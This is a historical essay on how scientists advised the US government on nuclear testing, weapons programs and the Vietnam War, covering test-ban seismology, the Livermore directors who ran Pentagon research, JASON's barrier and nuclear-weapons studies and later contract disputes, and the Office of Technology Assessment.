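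The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only after Kennedy agreed to continue extensive underground testing, maintain the weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve monitoring. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the AEC, thought these commitments greatly harmed the cause of disarmament. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. It took effect in October, and Pauling won the Nobel Peace Prize the same day.

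PSAC's prediction was largely correct. Fallout dropped sharply, but over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Whether the experts cancelled each other out

At the 1959 meeting, each government's experts supported its existing policy, and the diplomats got no agreed answer. The scientists achieved more over the whole five years. Bethe and Latter agreed about decoupling despite their political differences, and new measurements helped reduce the number of inspections the United States demanded from about twenty a year to seven.

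Although the experts on each side were evenly matched, they did not influence policy equally. Supporters of a complete ban had to persuade two-thirds of the Senate that monitoring would work, while opponents only had to keep enough senators in doubt. So Teller lost the vote on the limited treaty but still got much of what he wanted, since testing continued. How much he influenced that outcome is uncertain, because the Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress also opposed a complete ban, and the Soviet Union refused the inspections that might have won some of them over.

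The fallout critics probably had more effect on the treaty's form. It banned the tests that frightened the public but allowed underground tests, which seismologists were still arguing about. No document ties this choice to Pauling, and many other scientists had also warned about fallout.

### What later seismology settled

The first-motion method was very unreliable, because background noise often hides the start of a P-wave. Seismologists later found a better method that used surface waves, which the Berkner panel had recommended studying in 1959. An underground explosion produces much weaker surface waves than a shallow earthquake with a P-wave of the same size. In one early comparison, an explosion in Alaska's Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same P-wave magnitude would have reached about 6.1.

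Research on this method came too late to affect the 1963 treaty. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, according to Richards and Zavales. They also found that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion was close to zero a year, while Romney had estimated 100 to 500. Romney had made three errors, all of which made a ban look harder to verify. He overestimated the number of earthquakes, underestimated how well the network would detect them, and assumed that Soviet explosions would produce weaker waves than they did.

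Decoupling works, but mostly for small explosions. The National Research Council's seismologists concluded in 2012 that decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were not a credible option for the countries that most concerned the United States, but acknowledged that other specialists strongly disagreed. The seismologist Keith Koper (2019) wrote that the international monitoring system can detect ordinary underground explosions larger than about half a kiloton to one kiloton anywhere in the world. He estimated that monitors would need data from thousands more seismometers to find much smaller ones.

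## Weapons-laboratory physicists in senior defense posts

Bethe and Teller had to persuade the officials who made decisions about nuclear weapons, but the physicists Herbert York, Harold Brown and John Foster became such officials themselves. Each directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in California before serving as Director of Defense Research and Engineering (DDR&E), a post the three held in succession from 1958 to 1973.

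### The powers of the post

After Sputnik, Eisenhower followed PSAC's advice and created the post of a civilian director to supervise the armed services' research, as Primack and von Hippel recount in *Advising or Legitimizing*. Congress wrote the post into law in 1958. The director was the defense secretary's chief scientific adviser and could also approve, change or reject the services' development projects. By the late 1960s the director supervised a research budget of more than $7 billion a year. The services could still appeal the director's decisions to the secretary or to their friends in Congress.

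| | Director of Livermore | DDR&E | Later posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert York | 1952–1958 | 1958–1961 | Test-ban negotiator, 1979–1981 |
| Harold Brown | 1960–1961 | 1961–1965 | Secretary of the Air Force, 1965–1969; Secretary of Defense, 1977–1981 |
| John Foster | 1961–1965 | 1965–1973 | Executive at TRW, a defense contractor |

York took the job at 37, after serving as chief scientist of the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In June 1959 he ordered an end to Saturn, a large rocket that Wernher von Braun's team was developing for the Army, because he saw no military need for it. Others in the government protested, and the rocket survived a review that September. Eisenhower then moved von Braun's team to NASA, which later used a much larger Saturn to reach the Moon. York also resisted pressure from the Air Force and Congress to rush a nuclear-powered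 aircraft into flight. Kennedy canceled that program in March 1961, shortly before York left office.

Brown also helped stop projects. In November 1963 he recommended canceling Dyna-Soar, a piloted Air Force spaceplane, and Defense Secretary McNamara canceled it the next month. In 1977, as defense secretary himself, Brown advised President Carter to cancel the B-1 bomber and arm older B-52s with cruise missiles. He later supported other new weapons, including the MX missile and aircraft that could evade radar.

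Foster more often argued for building weapons. Unlike York and Brown, he did not advise Johnson against missile defense in 1967, and he later defended Safeguard before the Senate. He also reorganized research programs. In 1965 Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance favored abolishing ARPA. According to the anniversary history *DARPA*, the agency survived under Foster but handed its missile-defense research to the Army and gave up AGILE, its counterinsurgency program.

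Foster found that this authority did not keep him well informed. In *John S. Foster* (Aaserud 1991), an oral history, he said that he spent twelve-hour days reviewing programs and making decisions, and mostly knew only what visitors brought to his office. He asked outside scientists and the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's own advisory committee, what he was missing. Looking back, he doubted that he had sought enough independent opinions on missile defense. This is a self-report from two decades later, but he had little to gain by admitting it.

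### Whether the Pentagon chose people who agreed with it

The Pentagon chose from a narrow group. Foster recalled that when he succeeded Brown, Brown joked about the advantages of dealing with a dependable firm. All three men had spent years designing nuclear weapons or managing people who did. A person who thought the United States should stop developing such weapons was unlikely to have directed Livermore, so choosing from its directors excluded that view before any defense secretary compared candidates.

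Within those limits, the directors disagreed about important decisions. In August 1963 Brown testified for the Limited Test Ban Treaty as DDR&E, while Foster, who had succeeded him at Livermore, testified against it. McNamara supported the treaty but still gave Foster the Pentagon post two years later, so he evidently did not require a director to agree with the administration on arms control. He may have cared more about technical ability and experience running a large weapons program, which Livermore's directors had.

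Foster had opposed a test ban before he went to Washington, which also suggests that the job did not create his support for new weapons. Johnson's administration appointed him and Nixon's kept him, and he served for almost eight years. By his own account, no other director had stayed on from a Democratic administration into a Republican one. His views were useful to both presidents once they had decided to deploy a missile defense. Presidents can favor agreement by keeping officials as well as by appointing them, which may explain Foster's long tenure. A simpler explanation is that both administrations thought he was good at the job.

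### York's turn to arms control

York had helped develop the hydrogen bomb and led Livermore from the age of 30. After leaving the Pentagon, he became one of the best-known critics of the arms race. In 1964 he and Jerome Wiesner wrote in *Scientific American* that both superpowers were gaining military power while losing security, and that this problem had no technical solution. He published *Race to Oblivion* in 1970.

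In that book York argued that the United States had repeatedly sped up the arms race through its own choices, often without waiting to see what the Soviet Union would do. He partly blamed engineers and contractors who had used the alarm over Sputnik to sell weapons, and the nuclear-powered aircraft was one of his main examples. He had seen many of their proposals as DDR&E, and that experience made him hard to dismiss as uninformed.

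York's books are also his own accounts, and as a critic of the arms race, he had reason to emphasize the projects he had stopped and say less about the weapons he had helped build. Records from the time partly support him, showing that he tried to stop Saturn and opposed missile defense in private before he did so in public. But he was much freer to question the whole arms race after he left the Pentagon. In an oral history for the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, he argued that people fear an enemy's nuclear capabilities whether or not anyone is testing.

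York and Foster had directed the same laboratory and held the same Pentagon office, but they ended up with nearly opposite views. If the Pentagon hoped that appointing laboratory directors would secure their lifelong agreement, it failed with York. He still contributed his skill to the weapons programs while in office, and his later dissent did not undo that work.

### The laboratory directors and President Carter, 1978

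Carter came into office wanting the complete test ban that Kennedy had failed to get. In November 1977, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev dropped his demand that a ban exempt "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. American officials then had to decide how long a treaty should last and whether it should permit very small tests.

The directors of the two weapons laboratories, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests. They argued that without testing they would gradually lose confidence that the weapons worked, and that their best designers would leave. Energy Secretary James Schlesinger, whose department funded the laboratories, arranged for them to see Carter.

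In *The View from San Diego*, an interview for the Los Alamos laboratory's magazine in about 1981, Agnew told Mulkin that they spent almost two hours with President Carter. He said they "turned Carter around", so that Carter did not introduce a test ban he had been planning. His evidence was the number of enemies they had made on the other side.

The government's own papers show a smaller change. Carter's policy moved in steps:

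- **Until spring 1978** he sought a ban of indefinite length.
- **On May 20** he settled on a five-year treaty. He also ruled out tests in the kiloton range.
- **By midsummer** he had accepted three years. Brzezinski, in *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, set out the new position, which also allowed experiments equivalent to less than 100 pounds of explosive. Carter would tell the Senate that he intended to resume testing afterward unless studies showed this was unnecessary. He wrote "ok" on the draft.

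So Carter weakened the treaty but did not abandon it. According to *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010), he was still inclined in September to go ahead with a three-year ban.

The laboratories probably influenced the cut from five years to three. Burr writes that Schlesinger, the laboratory directors and the Joint Chiefs complained that they had been left out of the five-year decision. This was only partly fair, because the directors had answered written questions from the National Security Council staff on May 5. On June 12 Schlesinger argued that if Carter would not allow kiloton tests, the choice between three and five years would matter most for keeping the laboratories capable, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. A White House official offered to ask Carter whether he wanted to reopen the question. Within about two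 weeks, officials were discussing a new position. Agnew did not date his meeting with Carter, but the cut to three years is the change it could most plausibly have affected.

In *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President's Assistant*, Schlesinger (1978) then forwarded the directors' comments on the new position. He reported that three years was "clearly preferable" because it would delay the loss of design skill. He called a serious defect in the stockpile a real but low-probability danger.

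The directors' argument about reliability was weaker than their opposition suggested. In April Agnew had written to Representative Jack Kemp that, with enough money and materials and adequate non-nuclear testing, the laboratories could maintain the existing stockpile for at least ten years. The Federation of American Scientists, which favored a ban, quoted the letter in its FAS Public Interest Report (1978) and pointed out that ten years was twice the length of Carter's proposed treaty. In August Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor, joined Richard Garwin and the former Los Alamos theorist Carson Mark in writing to Carter that the government could keep its weapons reliable without nuclear tests.

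### Other reasons for Carter's retreat

The directors strengthened existing military opposition to a ban. Leonard (2017) found in the archives that the Joint Chiefs had opposed one as early as March 1977. At a White House meeting on May 2, 1978, General David Jones, speaking for the chiefs, cited the directors' opinion and doubt about detecting Soviet cheating as two reasons to oppose a ban. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* also records that he admitted the directors had been commenting on a treaty of indefinite length.

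Britain, which was worried about its own stockpile, proposed the fixed term. Congress was another obstacle. Carter needed two-thirds of the Senate for SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range missiles and bombers, and Brown and Schlesinger both warned that a fight over testing could cost him votes. In *Banning nuclear tests*, Kincade also blamed Carter for failing to explain his aims and lead public opinion.

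When York became the chief American negotiator in 1979, other officials had already weakened the treaty and relations with Moscow were getting worse. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, he later said, "all was lost." The laboratories had helped to delay and shorten the treaty. The delay may have mattered, because a treaty signed in 1978 would have reached the Senate before the invasion, though the chiefs and many senators would still have opposed it.

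### A scientist's influence and a laboratory's

Agnew thought that laboratory directors had influence because everyone knew they had nothing personal to gain. After he became president of General Atomic, a reactor company, he found that officials were more suspicious of him. But a director can have a large stake in a decision without gaining money from it. Los Alamos employed 6,000 people in a town of 20,000. In his letter to Kemp, Agnew wrote that the most significant reason to keep testing was to maintain the ability to design and develop weapons. That ability was the laboratory's main product, although he sincerely believed that the country's defense depended on it.

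One way to separate the two kinds of influence is to ask whether another person in the same job would have given the same advice. In 1978 the directors of both laboratories opposed a complete test ban, as did Michael May, a former director who was still at Livermore. Donald Kerr, the Energy Department official in charge of weapons programs, testified against the ban in Congress although the president he served supported it. York and Bradbury, who had left the laboratories, favored a ban. This pattern suggests that much of the influence belonged to the laboratories. But Foster had left Livermore long before and still strongly supported new weapons, so the pattern does not prove that the laboratories determined what their scientists believed.

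Brown's position is harder to interpret. In *Memorandum from Secretary of Defense Brown to the President's Assistant*, written before the May meeting, he suggested ways to continue some testing under a "comprehensive" ban, including a quota of perhaps two to five tests a year. James Callaghan, the British prime minister, told Carter in April that nobody would think they were serious about a ban that allowed explosions, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1978).

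At the May meeting, Brown argued that the United States should announce a plan to resume testing when the treaty ended, rather than just keep the option open. He said this would help the laboratories keep their staff and would be easier to sell to Congress. Anyone who wanted to extend the ban would then have to make the case for it. Late in Carter's term, he strongly supported a plan to increase American tests from 10–12 a year to about 20, according to a memo published by the State Department.

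Brown had directed Livermore, one of those laboratories, and may still have seen the problem as its director would. But any defense secretary would have had to deal with the Joint Chiefs and a skeptical Senate. Brown had also disagreed with his successor at Livermore in 1963 and 1967, so his old affiliation is weak evidence of his motives.

York tried to change how the laboratories chose their leaders. The University of California ran both under government contract, and in 1978 he sat on a committee reviewing the arrangement. Most of its members would support continued university management only with changes, including a board of overseers with a major role in selecting directors. Under the existing system, the university ran the search, but the Energy Department had to accept the candidate. Donald Kerr succeeded Agnew as head of Los Alamos when Agnew retired in 1979.

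## JASON, from the Vietnam sensor barrier to the 2019 contract dispute

JASON has more say over its own membership than the weapons laboratories had over their directors. Its members choose new colleagues, keep their university jobs, and study problems for the Pentagon and other agencies, mostly in the summer. An official who dislikes their advice cannot fire them. But officials grant their clearances, supply many of their questions, pay for the work and decide who may read it.

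### How the group works

Kenneth Watson, Marvin Goldberger and Keith Brueckner first considered starting a private consulting company. Charles Townes, whose research led to the laser, was vice president for research at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that did studies for the Pentagon, and he steered them there instead. The founders then listed the people they most wanted to work with. According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022), about 80 percent of those invited joined, and all of them were friends of the founders. Seven of the first members, about a third, later won Nobel Prizes. Recruiting through friendship would make it hard for a sponsor to pack the group with its own supporters, but it may also leave out people who think differently.

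Members met for about six weeks each summer and for a couple of long weekends during the academic year. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) reports that by the mid-1960s IDA was receiving about half a million dollars a year for the meetings. The money came from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

JASON chose its own topics, but largely from problems that mattered to the Pentagon. ARPA paid for a summer's studies as a block, and the group chose what to study after officials had briefed its members. Seymour Deitchman, an IDA engineer who worked with the group, writes in *An Insider's Account* that he never knew the Pentagon to turn a topic down. John Foster, who ran Pentagon research from 1965, told Aaserud that JASON's chairman came to him every fall to ask what the group should study. Foster looked for questions he would need answered by the following September, and he often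 found other people's suggestions better than his own.

Foster valued JASON partly for correcting the Pentagon's programs. He thought it might matter even more that its professors introduced their students to national security. He rejected complaints that its outspoken members were troublemakers. He also liked its speed. In the late 1980s, worried about Soviet spying in the new American embassy building in Moscow, he telephoned the head of JASON. Within about two months, several members had gone there and delivered a report.

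### The 1966 study for McNamara

By early 1966 the United States had been bombing North Vietnam for about a year, in a campaign called Rolling Thunder, but soldiers and supplies kept reaching the south along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and paths through Laos. Goldberger, who chaired JASON's steering committee, had come to think the American role in the war was immoral, and he wanted a realistic way out. George Kistiakowsky, Jerome Wiesner and two other well-connected scholars from Cambridge, Massachusetts, had independently proposed that scientists study the war. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed, and asked them to consider "a fence across the infiltration trails", among other ideas.

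The combined group had 47 scientists. Officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House briefed them, and they delivered their report around the beginning of September. It was so sensitive that only McNamara and two other officials received copies. Long extracts survive in the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, which became public in 1971. *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a booklet by antiwar scientists at Berkeley, reprints them.

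The scientists wrote that the bombing had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to fight in the south at the current level. North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry to destroy. Most of its weapons came from abroad, and it could easily repair or reroute its simple transport system. More bombing was unlikely to help, and the scientists saw no firm basis for knowing whether any feasible amount of force would achieve the government's aims. When they briefed John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, he was unhappy that they could not prove he had a winning strategy. Deitchman thought McNaughton took this as a failure of the study rather than a reason to rethink the strategy.

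As an alternative to the bombing, they proposed a barrier that aircraft would lay and maintain. It had two parts:

- **Against people on foot**, in a rugged area of about 100 by 20 kilometers, aircraft would scatter small mines to keep the North Vietnamese from opening new paths. The scientists assumed that soldiers would clear the mines from paths already in use, so aircraft would place microphones there. Patrol planes would listen day and night and call in strikes with more mines and cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives over an area.
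- **Against trucks**, in an area of about 100 by 40 kilometers, aircraft would place a microphone every mile or so along the roads, and bombers would attack when it picked up a convoy.

The scientists put the cost at about $800 million a year, mostly for mines and cluster bombs, and estimated these monthly needs:

| Item | Number per month |
|---|---|
| Small air-dropped mines | 20 million |
| Tiny noise-making explosives, to help the microphones detect people | possibly 25 million |
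| Cluster bombs | 10,000 |
| Microphones | 1,600 |
| Bombing flights | 500 |

The JASON scientists expected the North Vietnamese to sweep the mines, build shelters, fool the sensors and find new routes, so the United States would have to keep improving the barrier. Deitchman recalled telling McNamara that the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success. McNamara had already read the report and marked pages to ask about. On September 6 he flew to Massachusetts to discuss the barrier again, and he soon ordered the military to begin work on it.

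The Pentagon Papers conclude that the report had "a powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara. He had already suggested a barrier himself, but the scientists gave him a detailed plan and a reason to doubt the bombing. In October he told President Johnson that Rolling Thunder had neither affected infiltration nor broken North Vietnamese morale, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*. He proposed a barrier costing about $1 billion, which would also include fences and ground troops near the coast. Johnson let him build it but did not stop the bombing.

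### The barrier in use

The Joint Chiefs accepted the project but worried that its money would come out of their existing programs. An army general, Alfred Starbird, ran it under Foster's office, and by late 1967 the part aimed at trucks was working in Laos. Jets dropped sensors, some disguised as plants, that picked up sound or ground vibrations. A patrol plane relayed the signals to a computer center in Thailand, where staff used them to plan air strikes on targets the pilots usually didn't see.

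Officials claimed great success. In May 1969 Foster told senators about fields of sensors that soldiers had buried near their own positions, and said there had been "no case where the enemy has successfully come through". It is hard to know how Foster could be sure, since an enemy who slipped past the sensors might have left no record. His claim also had little to do with the barrier's original purpose of stopping traffic through Laos. In the spring of 1972 the North Vietnamese attacked in the south with tanks and other heavy equipment, a sign that the system had not cut off their supplies.

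The sensors did help American troops in battle. During the siege of the Marine base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, the military took the equipment meant for detecting people on foot and used it to find North Vietnamese positions and direct artillery at them. Deitchman thought this did much to end the siege, but he had helped design the system and get it used at Khe Sanh.

Goldberger had hoped that the barrier would replace the bombing, greatly reduce civilian casualties and let the war slowly die down. He later complained that it had become an addition to the bombing. Kistiakowsky, who had hoped for much the same, was devastated, according to Bridger, and quietly left government service. Donald Glaser, a JASON member who had worked on the bombing study, told the Berkeley group that he now thought it had been "a con job". The Pentagon got the scientists' skill, and the president ignored their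 main conclusion. This fits the definition of co-optation, but it could have happened without anyone planning it. McNamara seems to have shared the scientists' doubts about the bombing, and nothing in their proposal obliged Johnson to stop the bombing in exchange for the barrier.

A later episode is harder to explain as a disappointed attempt to end the war. In 1970 the Pentagon planned to close the office that had developed the barrier. The office's director, General John Deane, told Congress in 1971 that members of its scientific advisory committee had persuaded Foster to reconsider. Deane named six people, three of them JASON members: Richard Garwin, David Caldwell and Harold Lewis. The office stayed open to develop sensors for use around the world. The three may have had good military reasons, since Foster thought sensors could also detect tanks in European forests. But they were now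 helping to extend the technology without any promise of less bombing in return.

### Which group designed it

Members of JASON later disagreed about whether the group had designed the barrier. Freeman Dyson, one of its best-known physicists, said in a 1998 Web of Stories recording, *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, that the barrier was the work of "JASON East". He described this as a separate group in Massachusetts that used JASON's administration, and said the real JASON was in California.

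Goldberger had given nearly the opposite account in 1972. He agreed that people were wrong to credit JASON with the whole study, but said the barrier was the part JASON had worked on, at Santa Barbara in California. Deitchman's account supports Goldberger's. Deitchman remembered devising the basic scheme in one afternoon at a preliminary meeting in Massachusetts with five JASON members, including Fredrik Zachariasen, George Zweig and Henry Kendall. He then spent the summer at Santa Barbara helping write the barrier report. Goldberger had helped organize the study and Deitchman had helped design the barrier, so their accounts deserve more weight than Dyson's.

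Accounts differ on who did the bombing study. Goldberger implied that the Cambridge scholars did most of it, but Glaser said he had taken part himself, and Ienna and Turchetti credit 15 JASON scientists, including Murray Gell-Mann. Goldberger traced the idea of a barrier to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor.

### The 1967 study of nuclear weapons

Dyson worked on a different Vietnam problem, the possible use of nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1966, he and three JASON colleagues heard a senior military man at a party suggest dropping a nuclear weapon now and then to keep the other side guessing. Dyson later identified him as Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who advised Johnson. The four scientists could not tell whether he was joking, so they decided to work out what would happen if such weapons were used. Deitchman had heard similar talk at the Pentagon about using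 nuclear weapons to close mountain passes on the supply route, and thought McNamara or McNaughton might also have asked for the study.

Dyson, Gomer and colleagues completed a secret report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, in March 1967. They considered only attacks on military targets in the war zone and deliberately left out moral judgments. Dyson later said he had wanted to show that using nuclear weapons made no sense even from the most hard-boiled military point of view.

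The first problem with using nuclear weapons in Vietnam was finding targets. In war games, each nuclear strike killed or wounded about 100 enemy soldiers, but the players had committed large forces to short, intense battles, while soldiers in Vietnam moved in small groups under the trees. In one American exercise, a plane crew searching for troops and vehicles at 180 knots found none in eight flights.

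Nuclear explosions could block trails by knocking down forests, but "a tree can only be blown down once". The scientists guessed that after several hundred 100-kiloton weapons were used, 50,000 men could reopen many of the trails in a month or two. The United States would need about 3,000 weapons a year to replace Rolling Thunder with a nuclear campaign, since one weapon was as effective as about 12 ordinary bombing flights.

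American forces were much better targets. They were concentrated in 14 bases with about 70 target areas, each about two miles across. If the Soviet Union or China supplied nuclear weapons to the North Vietnamese or the guerrillas, about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons each could essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. Even a few would cause very high casualties. The scientists also expected the political effects of using nuclear weapons first to be "uniformly bad" (Nautilus Institute, *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*).

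The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, but there is little evidence that this study was the reason. Deitchman thought it had worked, because he heard no more talk of using them after he returned to the Pentagon in the fall of 1966, but he could not remember anyone raising the subject when the scientists met McNamara. His interviewer, Peter Hayes, pointed out that in February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for a study of nuclear options at Khe Sanh. Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, remembered no official reaction and knew of no evidence that the government had seriously considered using nuclear weapons. The four scientists had written that most military experts already opposed using them. They may have strengthened a view that officials already held, but nobody has identified a decision they changed.

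The Pentagon took 19 years to answer a Freedom of Information Act request for the report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Because the title had never been secret, physicists in France and Italy could learn that Dyson had written about using nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia, but not that he had argued against it.

### The protests of 1972

The Pentagon Papers made JASON's work on the barrier public in 1971, and other physicists soon began confronting its members about it. In April 1972 protesters occupied Columbia University's physics building for four days because five of its professors belonged to JASON, and they picketed some of the professors' homes. In June young scientists at the Collège de France in Paris prevented Gell-Mann from lecturing on quarks after he refused to answer questions about JASON. A summer school in Corsica closed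 a week early after Sidney Drell declined to denounce JASON before giving his lectures. In September protesters in Trieste, Italy, called five physicists war criminals, including Eugene Wigner, who replied that he was flattered.

Two of the European protesters, the physicists Marcello Cini and Jean-Pierre Vigier, had examined American weapons for the Russell Tribunal, an unofficial war-crimes inquiry that the philosopher Bertrand Russell set up in 1966. They concluded that fragmentation bombs served mainly to kill people, since the bombs could not destroy concrete or steel. JASON's supporters said that its members had made the war less brutal. The protesters answered that the members had endorsed weapons that would hit soldiers and civilians alike. JASON's scientists had described the area where the barrier would block people on foot as almost uninhabited, but Ienna and Turchetti describe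 the land along the trail as densely populated.

Brown and colleagues published their booklet that December. They argued that JASON's members criticized the government's methods but never its aims. The members had advised against the bombing because it was not working, not because it killed people. The Berkeley group also doubted that a few public dissenters proved JASON's independence. Garwin had opposed missile defense in public but had helped develop the electronic battlefield. The group suspected that the government tolerated his dissent because his secret work was useful. They thought it arrogant for scientists to rely on their private consciences when their work could decide whether people in other countries lived or died. They wanted JASON's members to stop working for the Pentagon and tell the public what they knew.

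The members gave different replies. Drell said the government needed critics on the inside as well as the outside. Goldberger said experience in JASON had made the opponents of missile defense credible. But when the Berkeley group asked why JASON had not stopped missiles with multiple warheads, he called JASON's advice "a one percent effect". Glaser thought the military had a legitimate role and should have good weapons, though he disagreed with American policy in Vietnam. He had not taken part in JASON since 1966 but had not resigned, because he wanted to keep his clearance in case he returned to government work.

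The booklet is an openly partisan source. Townes and Watson both objected to its summaries of their interviews, and Townes wrote that few sentences were free of substantial error. The Berkeley group published the summaries anyway, together with the letters of protest. Lewis, JASON's chairman, refused to correct the Berkeley group's list of JASON members, because anonymous callers had threatened to kill one family's children.

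The critics were right that JASON had accepted the government's aims as the starting point for its advice. But McNamara would probably not have met with an adviser who rejected the war outright, and a purely practical argument against the bombing was the most likely to persuade him. That argument did persuade McNamara, but not Johnson, who made the decision.

Several members left JASON over the war. Edwin Salpeter told Dyson that he wanted no association with a government doing such bad things. Dyson had concluded from his work for Britain's Bomber Command in World War II that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it. He also thought that resigning would make him look guilty. The members who stayed continued to work with the Pentagon despite the protests.

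### The disputes of 2002 and 2019

In 2002 DARPA, formerly ARPA, tried to choose new members of JASON, three of them according to the encyclopedia article *JASON (advisory group)*. JASON refused, and DARPA cut its ties with the group. This seriously threatened JASON because other agencies' money also reached it through DARPA. The Pentagon settled the matter by moving the group to its senior research and engineering office, with the nonprofit MITRE Corporation as manager, according to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019). JASON kept control of its membership but still depended on a single Pentagon contract.

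That contract ran for five years, and the Pentagon began replacing it in November 2018, according to Aftergood. On March 28, 2019, three days before it expired, officials announced that they would not award another and offered to pay for one study instead. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the department now needed only one study and that the decision made "the most economic sense". This explains why the Pentagon would buy fewer studies, but not why it would end an arrangement that other agencies used to buy theirs. Aftergood speculated that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a part, Physics World reported.

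The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, had JASON studies under way and wanted more. In April it offered the group a temporary contract. The final eight-month, $5 million contract covered studies of cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions at high altitude, and the aging of plutonium, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 23*.

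Congress wanted a permanent solution. Members of both parties and both chambers warned the Pentagon in a May 3 letter that losing JASON could harm national security, the Federation of American Scientists reported. They said Congress had long relied on JASON's advice. That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON and expected a different office, the one in charge of acquisition, to manage it. In the meantime, the NNSA extended its own contract with JASON for up to a year, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends JASONs Contract for One Year*.

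The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in its next budget, but the House added $3 million to cover the group's overhead, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in December 2020. JASON had survived because it had a second customer and allies in Congress. Its members' secure university jobs protected them as individuals but could not have kept the group going.

### JASON in 2026

JASON now has about 70 members. In May 2026 the Pentagon began looking for an organization to manage the group after August 27, when MITRE's contract was due to expire. It planned to consider only government-funded or university-affiliated research centers, citing the need for unbiased research, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*.

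The group's latest public dispute concerns plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The NNSA plans to make at least 80 new pits a year, and its working estimate for one of the two factories is $25 billion. The case for spending this money is much stronger if old pits are wearing out. In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years. In a two-page assessment in 2019, it urged the government to resume production "expeditiously", and the NNSA used this to help justify its plans (Liang, 2026, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*).

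The NNSA had rescued JASON that same year, so the 2019 advice might look like a favor to a sponsor. JASON's next report, a full study ordered by Congress, was less convenient for the agency. *Plutonium Aging* (March 2026) concluded that plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes so far did not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. But JASON had new evidence, including five years of NNSA research comparing old plutonium with new, so neither report shows by itself whether the sponsor influenced the group.

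The NNSA released a summary on August 7 but withheld the full report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) accuses the agency of trying to withhold the unclassified summary too. The organization opposes the new factories and treats the study as support for its position. But JASON also recommended that the government develop the ability to make pits, in case aging causes problems later. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how JASON weighed these two points.

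## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

JASON works mainly for the agencies that pay for its studies. In October 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to have technical experts who worked only for Congress.

Members of Congress had wanted technical advice of their own even before the disputes over missile defense and the supersonic transport. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often had to rely on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The two disputes later illustrated the problem, when the White House withheld Garwin's report on the supersonic transport and Foster gave senators a misleading account of a Safeguard review. In the 1972 House debate on creating OTA, Representative Charles Mosher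 said that executive agencies had Congress "constantly outmanned and outgunned".

### How OTA worked

A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, controlled OTA. The board approved each full study before it began and again before OTA released it. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critical paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Warner (1984) wrote that committees formally requested studies, but OTA's staff often suggested the topics to them first. According to the paper, board meetings averaged less than an hour because aides had usually settled any disagreements beforehand.

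In 1984 OTA had a budget of $14.84 million and a permanent staff of about 145, of whom around 100 were scientists, engineers, physicians and lawyers. It completed 15 to 20 full reports a year, each of which took one to two years and cost about $500,000. OTA produced about 750 publications in all, including shorter papers.

For each major study, OTA recruited a panel of 12 to 20 outsiders from science, industry, labor and consumer groups, who usually met three times to criticize the work. Up to 100 other people might review a draft. OTA's staff decided which criticisms to accept, so no single panelist or company could block a report.

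OTA's reports compared policy options without recommending one. The physicist Ashton Carter learned this method when he joined OTA in 1980. President Jimmy Carter (no relation) had proposed hiding 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the western desert, and OTA examined the alternatives, including trains, submarines and giant airships. "We looked at options, not answers," Ashton Carter wrote in Politico Magazine's *How A Divided Congress Could Unite Around Tech* (2018). Congress abandoned the shelter plan. Ashton Carter thought OTA's analysis had been essential to the debate, but the public had already ridiculed the plan and the new Reagan administration also disliked it.

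### Carter's paper on missile defense in space

In a televised speech on March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He then ordered a study of the technology, which the Pentagon carried out and summarized in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984). The Pentagon also set up an office to run the research program, which became known as SDI, or "Star Wars".

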